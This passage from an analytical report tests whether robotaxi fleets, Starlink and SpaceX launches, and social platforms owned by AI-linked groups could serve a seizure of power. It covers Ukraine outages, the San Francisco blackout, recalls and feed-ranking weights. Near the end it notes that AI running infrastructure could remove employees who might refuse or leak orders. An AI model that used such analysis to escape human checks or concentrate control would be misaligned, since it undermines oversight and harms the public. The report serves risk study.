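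Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, which together make up about two thirds of the fleet.

California publishes the best figures on rides. Waymo completed about 1.53 million rides there in September, or 357,000 a week, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That is about 170 a week for each car in San Francisco and Los Angeles. If all 4,000 of Waymo's cars were equally busy, they would provide nearly 700,000 rides a week nationwide. The four million rides a month in Herger's headline would be over 900,000 a week, which would require cars outside California to be nearly twice as busy as those in the state.

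Tesla's numbers are less certain. *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) reports that Robotaxi Tracker, a website that relies on public data and volunteer sightings, lists more than 1,300 Tesla robotaxis. Far fewer may be working at any one time. *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* (Lambert, 2026) reports that only eight were active in Austin over a whole week in September. As of Tesla's second-quarter report, its taxis in the San Francisco area still had safety drivers.

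The ten million miles that Tesla announced in December may include supervised trips. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026) put the driverless total at about two million miles at the end of September. To reach ten million nine weeks later without counting supervised trips, Tesla would have needed growth of almost 20 per cent a week. That is possible, since Tesla reported double-digit weekly growth, but very fast. Waymo had passed 200 million miles by August.

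Amazon's Zoox is much smaller. It builds a box-shaped vehicle with no steering wheel and seats that face each other. Zoox opened free rides to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 and in San Francisco two months later, with around 50 vehicles in the two cities. A software recall that December covered 332 vehicles, which is a rough indication of how many Zoox had built, not how many were carrying passengers.

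### Customers' cars and company fleets

Tesla can change how a customer's car behaves, but the customer decides where it goes, who sits in it and whether to plug it in. An owner who distrusts an update can usually delay it or leave the car parked. Tesla also had about 142,000 cars on operating leases at the end of June. Customers must eventually return these cars, but until then Tesla has little more physical control over them than over cars it has sold.

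Because Waymo runs its own fleet, it can send an empty car across a city, close a district to its cars or keep every vehicle in the depot. In the spring of 2026 it stopped its cars from using freeways, without needing any individual driver's agreement, and did not resume until the end of July, more than two months later.

A company that runs its own fleet can still depend on a partner. In Austin and Atlanta, passengers book Waymo cars through Uber, which also manages charging, cleaning and repairs. Waymo controls the driving, but the service would be very hard to run if Uber withdrew its staff and app.

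Tesla can choose how many of its new cars to keep, and its second-quarter report mentions "allocation decisions" between customers and its own fleet. It built about 464,000 vehicles in the third quarter. At that rate, keeping a tenth would add more than 46,000 cars to its fleet in three months, over eleven times as many as Waymo has now. Waymo must buy its vehicles from other carmakers, including the Chinese company Zeekr. Tesla therefore has enough cars for its robotaxi service, but it is short of proven driving software and permits.

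### The work behind a driverless taxi

In an interview, Wang Haojun, chief financial officer of the Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai, lists charging, insurance, maintenance, parking, mobile data, ground staff and remote operators among the large running costs of a fleet (quoted in 刘, 2026, *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后*). Most of these costs involve people or outside companies. Waymo has also paid DoorDash couriers to close doors that passengers left open, because a car cannot leave with a door open or shut the door itself.

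Remote assistants help when the software needs guidance, for example at a blocked lane. At Waymo they usually answer a question or suggest a path, and the car still steers itself. Waymo recorded 161,824 such stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, about 73 an hour. Hubbard found that the rate, 4.9 per 1,000 miles, was the same as in the previous quarter, so the need for help grew in proportion to miles driven. Early in 2026 Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, around half of them in the Philippines. A small team can support a large fleet as long as the requests arrive at different times.

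Mapping also limits where the cars can operate. Waymo uses detailed three-dimensional maps of each city and sends cars to record the streets before it opens a service there. Tesla relies on cameras and simpler maps, which should make it easier to move a car to a new city, but the company still tests there first and trains the local emergency services.

Both companies also need legal permission, which influences where their fleets can grow regardless of what their software can do. In August, California's utilities commission, which licenses taxi services, approved a Waymo expansion covering 18 counties. Tesla runs most of its robotaxis in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions.

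Alphabet also has to keep paying for Waymo's growth. "Other Bets", the division that contains Waymo, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). Other businesses in the division account for some of that loss, but an independent company with Waymo's costs would need very patient investors. Waymo has some patient investors of its own, and it recently borrowed $5 billion.

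### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, roughly a third of the city's electricity customers. Traffic lights went dark across several districts. Many of Waymo's cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic, even though their batteries were charged and their computers were working. The company suspended the service that evening and restarted it the next day.

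Waymo explained the failure a few days later. Its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes sends a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it can go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, most of them without trouble. But the power cut caused a surge of requests, and cars waited at junctions while the assistants worked through them.

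Waymo had designed the confirmation step as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Afterwards, it gave the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also revised its emergency procedures and promised closer coordination with the city and more training for police and fire crews. The software change deals with the cause of this queue, but a flood, an earthquake or a mobile network failure could create another by leaving many cars in need of help at once.

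The speed of the failure counts most against the fleet on the independence test. The fleet lost much of its usefulness within hours, not over weeks as batteries and tyres wore out, because of a fault in a public system that Waymo does not control. A group trying to seize power could expect blackouts, closed roads and crowds, and its robotaxis would need the most human help in those conditions.

Musk wrote on X that the power cut had not affected Tesla's robotaxis. Tesla's cars in San Francisco had people in the driver's seat, so the comparison is better evidence for human drivers than for Tesla's software.

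### Recalls and suspensions

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, after the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, found that its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive. A US recall is a legal process for fixing a safety defect, and Tesla carried this one out by sending the cars new software with more warnings.

That recall is evidence of both the regulator's power and Tesla's. NHTSA got Tesla to change two million cars against the company's wishes, but it relied on Tesla to write and deliver the software and had no way to send it to the cars itself. If a maker refused to cooperate, officials could fine it, stop its sales or go to court, all of which take longer than an update.

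In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles, its whole fleet or close to it at the time, because its cars had driven past school buses that were stopped to let children on or off. Waymo had sent every car a software update in November, but the Austin school district reported further violations after that, so getting the cars to stop reliably took far longer than distributing the update.

A regulator can stop a fleet quickly by suspending its permit. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide within days, and General Motors stopped funding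 the robotaxi business in December 2024.

General Motors and the head of Cruise both had clear authority over Cruise's cars, but neither could keep the service running after one state agency withdrew permission. The suspension worked because the company obeyed it. An owner openly defying the law might ignore a suspension, and the state would then need police to stop or impound the cars. Police could do this with a few hundred taxis whose depots are known, but it would be much harder with millions of private cars.

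Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, may test NHTSA's power again. American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA can ask for proof. 苏 reported that NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests about the Cybercab's certification, with answers due on October 30. NHTSA is also investigating Tesla's driver-assistance software. Condon (2026) noted in *A SpaceX-Tesla megamerger could benefit both companies and Elon Musk's personal fortune* that a Congress hostile to Musk could add to the pressure.

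### Which models do the driving

None of the groups uses its lab's main AI model to drive its vehicles. Tesla trains FSD in its own data centres in Texas. Grok is available in the cars as an assistant that can make phone calls, play music and adjust the heating. Zoox has its own driving software, separate from the general models Amazon sells.

Waymo has used models from its sister lab, Google DeepMind, for research and simulation, though the software that drives its taxis is still its own. In 2024 its researchers built EMMA, an experimental driving model, on Google's Gemini. In 2026 Waymo introduced a simulator based on Genie 3, a DeepMind model that generates virtual worlds. It uses the simulator to practise for rare events such as a tornado or an animal in the road.

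Speed is one reason for this separation. A car on a freeway covers about 30 metres a second, so the driving model has to run on the car's own computer rather than wait for a data centre. Condon mentions a satellite link as one possible benefit of a merger. It would help in places without a mobile signal, but the car would still need onboard software.

A better version of Grok or Gemini could therefore improve the cars' driving only through later updates, by helping engineers write code, sort recordings and create simulated tests. On the command test, the operators already control their robotaxis centrally, but their labs have added little to that control so far.

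### What a fleet can supply

A robotaxi fleet can carry people and small loads along roads. Waymo's 51,000 daily rides in California amount to about one for every 760 residents, which matters to regular passengers but hardly to the state's transport as a whole. The fleet has some spare capacity, since Waymo drove nearly half of its miles there in the third quarter without a passenger, though many of those were trips to pick someone up.

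The cars also record their surroundings. Police have used legal orders to get footage from Waymo, and Reuters reported in 2023 that Tesla employees had shared private images from customers' cars with one another. Tesla's much larger fleet can record more than Waymo's, even though most Teslas have drivers, because the cameras work whoever is driving. But continuously collecting video from all of them would use a great deal of mobile data, and a company would have to search the video to learn anything from it.

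Owners can also withhold a service. If Waymo closed tomorrow, its passengers could take a bus, drive or call an ordinary taxi. A city might have few alternatives, however, if robotaxis had replaced most private cars and human taxi drivers. Tesla has more potential leverage today because millions of people depend on cars that run its software. Using that leverage would be very visible and would turn customers against the company.

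Self-driving cars could carry people to a building, but they are a poor substitute for the guards, technicians and clerks whose cooperation a seizure of power would need. A car cannot repair a power line or unload its own cargo, and people can easily stop one by standing in front of it. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people set several Waymo cars on fire, and the company withdrew its service from the area.

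### The five tests applied to vehicles

| Vehicles | Scale | Command | Authority | Independence | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' Teslas | Passes | Partial: Tesla can update them, but they need drivers | Partial: Tesla has its own board, and customers hold the cars | Fails: owners charge, park and maintain them | Partial: cameras and leverage over owners |
| Tesla's robotaxis | Fails | Partial: central control, but Grok does not drive | Partial: Tesla has its own board | Fails | Partial: transport and cameras |
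| Waymo | Partial: significant in a few cities | Partial: central control, but Gemini does not drive | Passes | Fails | Partial: transport and cameras |
| Zoox | Fails | Partial: central control, with separate driving software | Passes | Fails | Partial: transport and cameras |

The results on scale could change fairly soon. Waymo aims to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. Growing from 4,000 to 20,000 in 14 months would mean doubling about every six months. At that pace, Waymo would have a million cars in roughly four years, though it would also need depots, chargers and permits for all of them.

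Tesla could make cars that people already own driverless with a software update. Of the vehicles covered here, these come closest to RAND's warning about machines "a software update away" from misuse. Musk has missed targets for robotaxis too. He planned to have 500 in Austin by the end of 2025, but 刘 counted about 20 running without supervision in June 2026. Even with the update, Tesla would need owners' consent to use their cars as taxis. Without that consent, it would have to take control of vehicles parked on other people's property.

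## Satellites, launch and internet access

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, has affected the course of the war in Ukraine. Ukraine's army has relied on it since 2022, and SpaceX's decisions about where it works, and for whom, have helped and hindered both sides. No other asset in the four groups has a comparable record of private decisions affecting states.

### How the network carries traffic

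A Starlink customer needs a terminal, a flat antenna about the size of a pizza box that steers its beam electronically to follow satellites across the sky. A request for a web page travels in four steps:

1. The terminal sends it by radio to a satellite overhead.
2. The satellite passes it down to a ground station, or by laser to other satellites until one of them can reach a ground station.
3. The ground station sends it over ordinary cables to the website's server.
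4. The reply comes back along a similar route.

Older satellite internet services use geostationary satellites, which orbit at 35,786 kilometres and so stay above the same point on Earth. The distance causes a noticeable delay. The request and the reply each go up and down once, so the shortest possible delay is

t = 4h / c

where h is the satellite's altitude and c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. At geostationary height the delay is nearly half a second. For a satellite at 2,000 kilometres, the top of low Earth orbit, it is less than three hundredths of a second, which is short enough for a video call or for flying a drone by remote control. But a low satellite covers only a small part of the Earth and soon passes out of view, so the operator needs a great many of them.

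SpaceX can restrict Starlink service by area or by terminal. Starlink divides the ground into hexagonal cells, and SpaceX can stop serving a cell, which cuts off the terminals in it. It can also block a single terminal, because each one has an identity and an account. In Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* (2026), a volunteer in Ukraine who used to build internet infrastructure said that SpaceX knows exactly where every terminal is.

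SpaceX can combine these controls in a rule, for example by connecting a terminal only if it is on an approved list, inside a permitted area and moving below a certain speed. Unlike Tesla owners, who can usually delay an update, Starlink customers cannot delay a change to the network.

### Size, launches and government customers

SpaceX reported about 9,600 satellites and 10.3 million subscribers in 164 countries and other markets at the end of March 2026. The June figures below come from the broker XTB and from Fortune, and the September figures from Telecompaper's *SpaceX Q3 revenues nearly triple on AI business expansion, Starlink growth*.

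| | End of March 2026 | End of June 2026 | End of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 9,600 | 10,200 | 11,100 |
| Subscribers | 10.3 million | 12.0 million | 13.6 million |
| Revenue from connectivity in the quarter | $3.26 billion | $4.29 billion | $5.25 billion |

SpaceX counts each service line as one subscriber and leaves out customers with negotiated contracts, such as airlines and armies. If three people share each line, Starlink connects about 41 million people at home or at work, about 0.5 per cent of the world's population. It matters most in places with no good alternative, such as ships, remote villages and battlefields.

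About 650 of the satellites in orbit in March connected directly to ordinary mobile phones, and about 7.4 million phones and other devices used them each month. SpaceX offers this service through about 30 mobile phone companies, so it shares control of those customers with them.

SpaceX also controls most of the world's launch capacity. Every year since 2023, it has carried more than 80 per cent of the mass launched into orbit worldwide. It made 170 launches in 2025. According to Starlink's progress report, more than 120 of them carried Starlink satellites. Much of the mass is therefore SpaceX's own cargo, so the 80 per cent figure overstates how much other satellite operators depend on the company.

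The US government depends heavily on SpaceX. In 2025 the company flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy national security missions and all five of NASA's crew and cargo missions to the International Space Station. SpaceX warns in its prospectus that it may put its own payloads ahead of additional government contracts and other customers to meet its goals for computing in orbit.

Starshield is the secure satellite network SpaceX built for US government and national security work. SpaceX distinguishes it from the ordinary Starlink service, which it also sells to public bodies. US Starshield contracts are worth more than $6 billion over several years, according to XTB's account of the second quarter. Federal agencies provided about a fifth of SpaceX's 2025 revenue, or roughly $3.7 billion.

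### Crimea and Kherson in 2022

Ukraine turned to Starlink early in the war, after a cyberattack disrupted another satellite operator. Western officials blame Russia for the attack. SpaceX supplied the first terminals, and governments including Poland's and Germany's donated more. SBS's *'Ignorance and a big ego'* (2023) reports that private donations and a contract with a US foreign aid agency supported the service.

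Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk started a dispute over Starlink coverage in Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014. Isaacson wrote that Musk had ordered Starlink to disable coverage there because he feared that a planned Ukrainian attack on Russian ships at Sevastopol could provoke nuclear retaliation. Musk replied that Starlink had never covered Crimea and that he had refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage there for the attack. Isaacson later conceded that his account was flawed.

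In both versions, Musk personally decided whether a Ukrainian operation would have a connection. But the corrected version is weaker evidence of his power, because companies often decline to supply military operations, whereas switching off a service that soldiers are already using is much more drastic.

Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered a Starlink shutdown in late September 2022, while Ukraine was trying to retake land around the southern city of Kherson. *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (Daily Asian Age, 2025), a reprint of the investigation, cites three people familiar with the order, who said Musk told a senior engineer, Michael Nicolls, to cut coverage in areas that included Kherson and part of the Donetsk region. Nicolls told colleagues, "We have to do this". Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals, and their cells went dark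 on an internal map.

At the front, surveillance drones lost their connections and long-range artillery units struggled to hit targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said troops failed to surround a Russian position in the town of Beryslav as a result. Ukraine later retook Beryslav and Kherson, so the outage delayed the offensive but did not stop it.

SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but did not identify an error. Musk did not respond to Reuters, though he had written on X in March 2025 that "We would never do such a thing." Reuters could not establish his motive, the exact date or how long the outage lasted. Its sources believed Musk feared nuclear retaliation, a concern some senior US officials shared. The report relies on unnamed sources, but people close to SpaceX and people at the front independently described the same loss of service.

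If Reuters is right, Musk needed one engineer to pass on his order and a few colleagues to carry it out. Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon during the outage and got little explanation. On the authority test, Musk's control was about as direct as possible, and it did not depend on the voting shares he now holds in a public company.

SpaceX has acknowledged a narrower restriction. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had never intended Ukraine to use Starlink for offensive purposes and had taken steps to prevent some uses, including drone attacks. SpaceX had therefore claimed the right to decide how an army at war could use its network, even setting aside the Kherson report.

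### Cutting off Russian terminals in February 2026

Russian forces also used Starlink, on terminals they obtained through other countries. By January 2026 they were attaching these terminals to drones in large numbers. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) gives the example of the Molniya, a cheap drone made partly of plywood and foam with an average range of 30 kilometres. With Starlink, Russian operators could use such drones against vehicles up to 100 kilometres behind the front.

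The Washington Times (2026) pointed out that SpaceX could not switch off service across the area because Ukrainian troops were also using Starlink there. SpaceX worked with Ukraine to separate the two armies' terminals. The Insider reports that a speed limit was in place by January 31, cutting the signal to terminals that moved faster than 90 kilometres an hour. On February 2, Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a whitelist of approved terminals. Soldiers registered theirs through the military system DELTA, and civilians used government service centres or an official website. SpaceX disconnected terminals in Ukraine that were not on the list.

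According to TechSpot, Musk had already written on February 1 that the steps against unauthorised Russian use seemed to have worked. Three weeks later, the Institute for the Study of War found that the block was reducing Russia's ability to hit supply lines at long range, but did not expect it to stop the strikes. Russian forces were already extending the range of their glide bombs and using larger drones to carry small ones closer to their targets.

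*How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* (Kolomychenko, 2026) concludes that Russian troops faced slower coordination and poorer drone video, but their command system did not collapse because they still had military radios and fibre-optic cables behind the front. Some also tried to get around the Starlink block, for example by recruiting Ukrainians to register smuggled terminals.

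This episode is the least disputed of the Ukrainian cases because SpaceX and Ukraine both announced their actions. Ukraine chose which terminals belonged on the list, but only SpaceX could enforce it. Within days, a private company had deprived one of the world's largest armies of a useful weapon, and Russia had no legal or commercial way to get it back.

### Speed limits on Ukrainian drones in October and November 2026

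Eight months later, Ukraine's own drones slowed down. Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026) reported the first complaints on October 14, from Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky, and Serhii Sternenko, a former adviser to the defence minister.

According to *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026), the limit capped drones that used Starshield at 160 kilometres an hour, about half the usual speed of some of Ukraine's most-used models. Ukrainian pilots use Starshield-connected drones to ram Russia's jet-powered attack drones and to strike supplies and command posts up to 200 kilometres behind the front.

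Musk accused Ukraine of breaking Starlink's terms of service by using the civilian network for lethal attacks, and said this "loophole" was now closed. Ukrainian officials disputed the accusation, according to Scripps News' *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms* (2026). Musk denied responsibility for Starshield, saying its use was up to the US government.

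On November 12 Zelensky said that a limit of 161 kilometres (100 miles) an hour applied along the whole front line and in occupied territory. Meduza's *Zelensky says Starshield again being restricted at the front* (2026) quotes him as saying that some Russian drones had hit their targets because the interceptors were too slow. Cook reports that Zelensky said SpaceX had denied any restriction and blamed a technical issue, but that he did not believe this. A limit of exactly 100 miles an hour along an entire front looks more like a setting than a fault, but it does not show who chose it.

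*New Starlink restrictions disrupt Ukrainian drone missions* (Katola, 2026) reported Sternenko's suggestion, which remains unproven, that the Trump administration might have asked for the limits. US senators were trying to find out who had given the order, according to *Starshield speed limits return in Ukraine as senators demand to know* (Bellini, 2026).

The answer matters for the authority test. If SpaceX acted alone, Musk has the same power over Starshield that he reportedly used over Starlink in 2022. If the US government gave the order, it controls how Starshield is used. Ukraine had little recourse in either case. The episode also complicates the bottleneck argument, which assumes that others will see a danger and respond. Everyone at the front noticed the effect, but even US senators did not know whom to hold responsible.

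### What SpaceX needs from others

SpaceX needs many governments' permission to operate. The US Federal Aviation Administration licenses its launches and can ground a rocket after an accident, as it did after several test flights of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, including the twelfth in May 2026. The Federal Communications Commission authorises Starlink's radio frequencies in the United States, and other countries have their own regulators. Governments coordinate frequencies through the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency.

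These licences limit where SpaceX can legally sell Starlink more than where the service can work. SpaceX says it can technically serve everywhere on Earth, and Russian troops used thousands of terminals even though Starlink was never officially on sale in Russia. A government can ban sales, block payments and confiscate terminals, but it cannot easily find every small antenna in the country. A network owner willing to break the law could therefore keep some service running after losing a licence.

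In August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's Brazilian assets and barred it from making financial transactions there because of alleged violations by X. SpaceX did not own X at the time, and only Musk linked the two companies. SpaceX says it can respond to such measures by serving customers for free, which keeps them connected but loses money. A cross-holding can also give a government more ways to punish its owner.

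The satellites depend less on any one place than Waymo's cars do. If a country seized the ground stations on its territory, satellites could pass some of the traffic by laser to stations elsewhere. The loss of a major station or data centre could still disrupt the network, and SpaceX warns that it could affect control of the satellites.

If launches stopped, the satellites already in orbit would keep working until they failed or ran out of fuel. Assuming each lasts five years and their ages are spread evenly, a network of 11,100 would lose about 43 a week, and half would be left after two and a half years. As long as engineers and ground stations kept Starlink running from day to day, its service would decline much more slowly than Waymo's, which San Francisco's power cut disrupted in a few hours.

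The US government has the most leverage over SpaceX because the company's main offices, factories and launch sites are under its jurisdiction. It can also end contracts at its convenience. But replacing SpaceX would take a long time, and Musk used that dependence during a public quarrel with President Trump in 2025, when he threatened to retire the spacecraft that NASA needs to transport astronauts and cargo. Daily Asian Age's reprint reports that NASA's lawyers felt they had to consider whether the threat counted as notice that SpaceX was ending the contract.

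Trump threatened to cancel government contracts with Musk's companies, and Musk withdrew a threat of his own. The government has since given SpaceX more Starshield work. Neither side could easily do without the other, so Starlink is independent of most governments only as long as Washington tolerates what its owner does.

Customers can also respond, though more slowly. SpaceX warns in its prospectus that governments may hesitate to rely on its services if they think the company might restrict those services for geopolitical reasons. Each restriction gives other countries a reason to pay for an alternative.

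### Rival networks

Those alternatives are still small. Starlink had 9,600 satellites in March, about three quarters of all active satellites that can manoeuvre. All other operators combined therefore had roughly 3,200 such satellites, including those of Amazon and the European and Chinese networks, as well as satellites not used for internet access.

Amazon's satellite network is not yet open, and the company relies on SpaceX for some of its launches. SpaceX could slow a competitor by giving that competitor's satellites low priority, though launch contracts and competition law would make this risky. A country that wants a network no American company can obstruct needs access to rockets as well as satellites.

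SpaceX expects its Chinese competitors to benefit from government support. A state-backed network can keep growing even if it loses money, which makes China better placed than most countries to do without Starlink. European governments also have a reason to want their own network, since Musk's decisions have affected a war on their continent.

Russia's experience shows how hard it can be to replace Starlink quickly. Neither of two Russian alternatives could do what the smuggled terminals had done. Kolomychenko notes that the Gonets satellite system, in development since the 1990s, can carry only short text messages. The operator Gazprom Space Systems uses slower geostationary satellites.

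SpaceX's satellite total grew by about 900 in the third quarter of 2026. A rival starting from zero and growing at the same pace would need about three years to reach Starlink's 11,100, and Starlink would probably be larger by then. Premise 3 of the bottleneck argument seems right for satellites, but the years it takes to build a network also protect the company that already has one.

### Data centres in orbit

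SpaceX also wants to run AI models in space. In June 2026 it expected to begin launching satellites with AI chips as early as 2028, and said its plans could require up to a million of these satellites. They would use orbits with nearly constant sunlight. SpaceX says solar panels in space can generate more than five times as much energy per unit of area as panels on the ground. The satellites would also need no connection to a crowded power grid.

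Mass is a serious obstacle. SpaceX describes launching 100 gigawatts of computing a year on satellites that provide 100 kilowatts per tonne:

100 GW ÷ 100 kW per tonne = 1,000,000 tonnes a year

Putting 100 gigawatts of data centres into orbit each year would require SpaceX to launch about a million tonnes a year, roughly 450 times the 2,213 tonnes it launched in 2025. Starship is designed to carry 100 tonnes, so this would take 10,000 flights a year, or more than one an hour. Even one gigawatt, roughly the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus data centres in March 2026, would weigh 10,000 tonnes, more than everything SpaceX had launched in its history up to then.

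Heat is another difficulty. A data centre on Earth uses air or water to carry heat away from its chips, but a satellite can only radiate it into space. The power that a surface radiates is

P = εσAT⁴

where A is its area, T is its temperature in kelvins, σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸) and ε measures how well the surface radiates, with a maximum of 1. At 60°C and with ε at 0.9, each square metre gets rid of about 630 watts. A 100-kilowatt satellite would need about 80 square metres of radiator panel, even if both sides faced cold space.

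It would also need about 245 square metres of solar panel, assuming the panels convert 30 per cent of sunlight into electricity. SpaceX's target allows one tonne for both kinds of panel, the chips, the structure and the engines. Even if the panels took up the whole tonne, they could weigh only about three kilograms per square metre. The target is physically possible but requires very light construction.

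SpaceX lists further problems in its prospectus. Nobody could easily repair or upgrade the chips, radiation could damage them, and the satellites would wear out sooner than the equipment they carry. SpaceX had never operated such a satellite when it filed. The company also says that the plan needs far more chips than it can currently obtain, and a fully reusable Starship to make economic sense at scale. Cheaper energy on Earth would weaken the case for the project.

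Alphabet's Google also has an orbital computing project, called Project Suncatcher, which faces the same limits on heat and repair. Google has no rockets of its own, so it would have to buy launches, quite possibly from SpaceX.

If orbital data centres worked, local officials could not cut off their electricity or send police to seize them. SpaceX would still need ground stations, licences and regular launches of replacement satellites, and a court could still give orders to its staff. Orbital data centres might eventually make an AI lab more independent, but they add nothing to any group's capacity today.

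### Whether xAI makes a difference

Musk's power over battlefield communications came from his control of Starlink, not from AI. The refusal over Crimea and the reported order over Kherson both date from September 2022, the year before he founded xAI. Fedorov announced the whitelist on the day SpaceX acquired xAI, but checking a terminal's identity and speed requires no language model.

The merger still matters for the bottleneck argument. If xAI gained a clear lead, its owner would already have a worldwide communications network and most of the world's launch capacity. Another lab with an equally good model would have to build both or negotiate for them.

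AI could also reduce the number of employees whose cooperation Musk needs. Reuters reported that his order passed through an engineer and several colleagues, any of whom could have refused, and three people who knew about it later talked to reporters. If AI systems ran the network and obeyed its owner, fewer people could object or tell anyone. SpaceX already automates part of the work. Its satellites made more than 1,000 collision-avoidance manoeuvres a day in 2025, but the system that controls them is separate from Grok.

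### The five tests applied to satellites and rockets

| Asset | Scale | Command | Authority | Independence | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink | Passes | Partial: central control, but Grok adds little | Passes | Partial: resilient in orbit, exposed to the US government | Partial: can connect or cut off people who rely on it |
| Starshield | Unclear | Partial: central control, but Grok adds little | Partial: the US government may decide its use | Fails: depends on one government | Partial: military communications |
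| SpaceX's rockets | Passes | Partial: central control, but Grok adds little | Passes | Fails: launches need licences | Partial: influence over who reaches orbit |
| Amazon's satellites | Fails: service not yet open | Partial: central control, separate from its AI models | Passes | Fails: other companies launch them | Unproven |
| Data centres in orbit | Fails: still a plan | Unproven | Passes for SpaceX | Unproven | Unproven |

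How much people depend on Starlink varies with who they are and what other connections they have. For troops in a region with damaged cables and heavy jamming, losing it can ruin an operation. In most large cities, a Starlink shutdown would leave most residents online because they have fibre and mobile networks. SpaceX admits these may be cheaper or more reliable there.

Starlink could be more useful for keeping a group's own supporters connected if a government shut down the ordinary internet. These supporters would need terminals and electricity, and soldiers could search for the antennas. Starlink would not give them an audience, because an internet provider does not choose what its customers read or whom they believe.

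## Social platforms, phones and browsers

X, Facebook, YouTube and Google Search help determine what people read and watch, while Starlink does not. That makes them the groups' main way of addressing the distribution gap.

Owning such a service can let the owner reach people, choose what they see, and change what they think or do. Reach requires only that people open the service, while choosing what they see requires control of the software that ranks items. Changing what people think or do is harder, because friends, newspapers and their own opinions also influence them. User numbers measure only reach, although people often cite them as if they measured influence.

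### How many people the groups reach

SpaceX reports that X and Grok together had about 550 million monthly users in March 2026, up from 520 million three months earlier. About 117 million of them, roughly a fifth, used Grok's AI features. The count covers registered users who opened either service at least once in 30 days, and SpaceX tries not to count the same person twice. It also reports 1.3 billion accounts active over a year, but warns that this figure may include bots and spam.

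Meta reaches far more people than SpaceX. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that an average of 3.64 billion people a day used Facebook, Messenger, Instagram or WhatsApp in the third quarter of 2026, more than two fifths of the world's population. Meta's figure counts daily users, whereas SpaceX's total includes people who open X only once a month.

Google said in October 2024 that seven of its products each had more than two billion monthly users. They include Search, YouTube, the Chrome browser and the Android phone operating system.

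| Service | Users | Period |
|---|---|---|
| X and Grok together | About 550 million a month | March 2026 |
| Grok's AI features | About 117 million a month | March 2026 |
| Meta's apps | 3.64 billion a day | July to September 2026 |
| Google Search, YouTube, Chrome and Android | More than 2 billion a month each | October 2024 |

Very little of this reach extends to China, where the government blocks most of these services and Android phones usually come without Google's software.

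A large audience helps a new AI product gain users quickly, but most of that audience may ignore it. Meta launched an AI agent called Muse in the third quarter, along with Muse Wonder, which it calls its first frontier model (Meta, 2026). Veiga reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts by late October. Few start-ups could sign up that many people so quickly, but they are a tiny fraction of the people who use Meta's apps every day.

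### How a ranked feed works

Early social networks showed people the posts of accounts they followed, newest first. Most platforms now use a ranked feed, in which software picks and orders the posts for each user. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, explain that these systems mostly choose items that they predict will bring views, clicks, watch time and other engagement. The process has four steps:

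1. The software gathers candidates, perhaps 1,500 posts out of hundreds of millions, from accounts the user follows and from strangers.
2. A model predicts how likely the user is to like, share, answer or report each one.
3. The software turns these predictions into a score.
4. Further rules remove some posts and move others, for example to stop one author from filling the screen.

The score is a weighted sum:

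score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(repost) + w₃ × P(reply) + …

P is the predicted probability of each action, and w is the weight the company gives that action. When X published much of its ranking code in 2023, a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 13.5 and a report of abuse −369.

Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 2 per cent chance of reposting it and a 1 per cent chance of replying. The photo scores 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.135 = 0.205. An angry political post has a 4 per cent chance of a like, 1 per cent of a repost and 4 per cent of a reply, so it scores 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.54 = 0.57 and ranks well above the photo, even though the user is less likely to like it. If there is also a 0.1 per cent chance that the user reports the post, its score drops by 0.369 to 0.201, just below the photo.

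A company can reorder everyone's feed by changing a single weight, without deleting or writing anything. It can also limit which posts become candidates, retrain the model that makes the predictions, or add a rule that raises or lowers particular accounts. Followers can see that an account has been banned, but a lower score is much harder to spot, since an author's posts may also reach fewer people because they are less interesting.

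In newer code that X published in January 2026, a model adapted from Grok's design makes the predictions and replaces most of the hand-written rules. The model is separate from the Grok chatbot, but it links X to its AI lab much more closely than Tesla's cars or Starlink's satellites are linked to theirs. Google has gone further with Search, where Gemini writes many of the answers that appear above the links.

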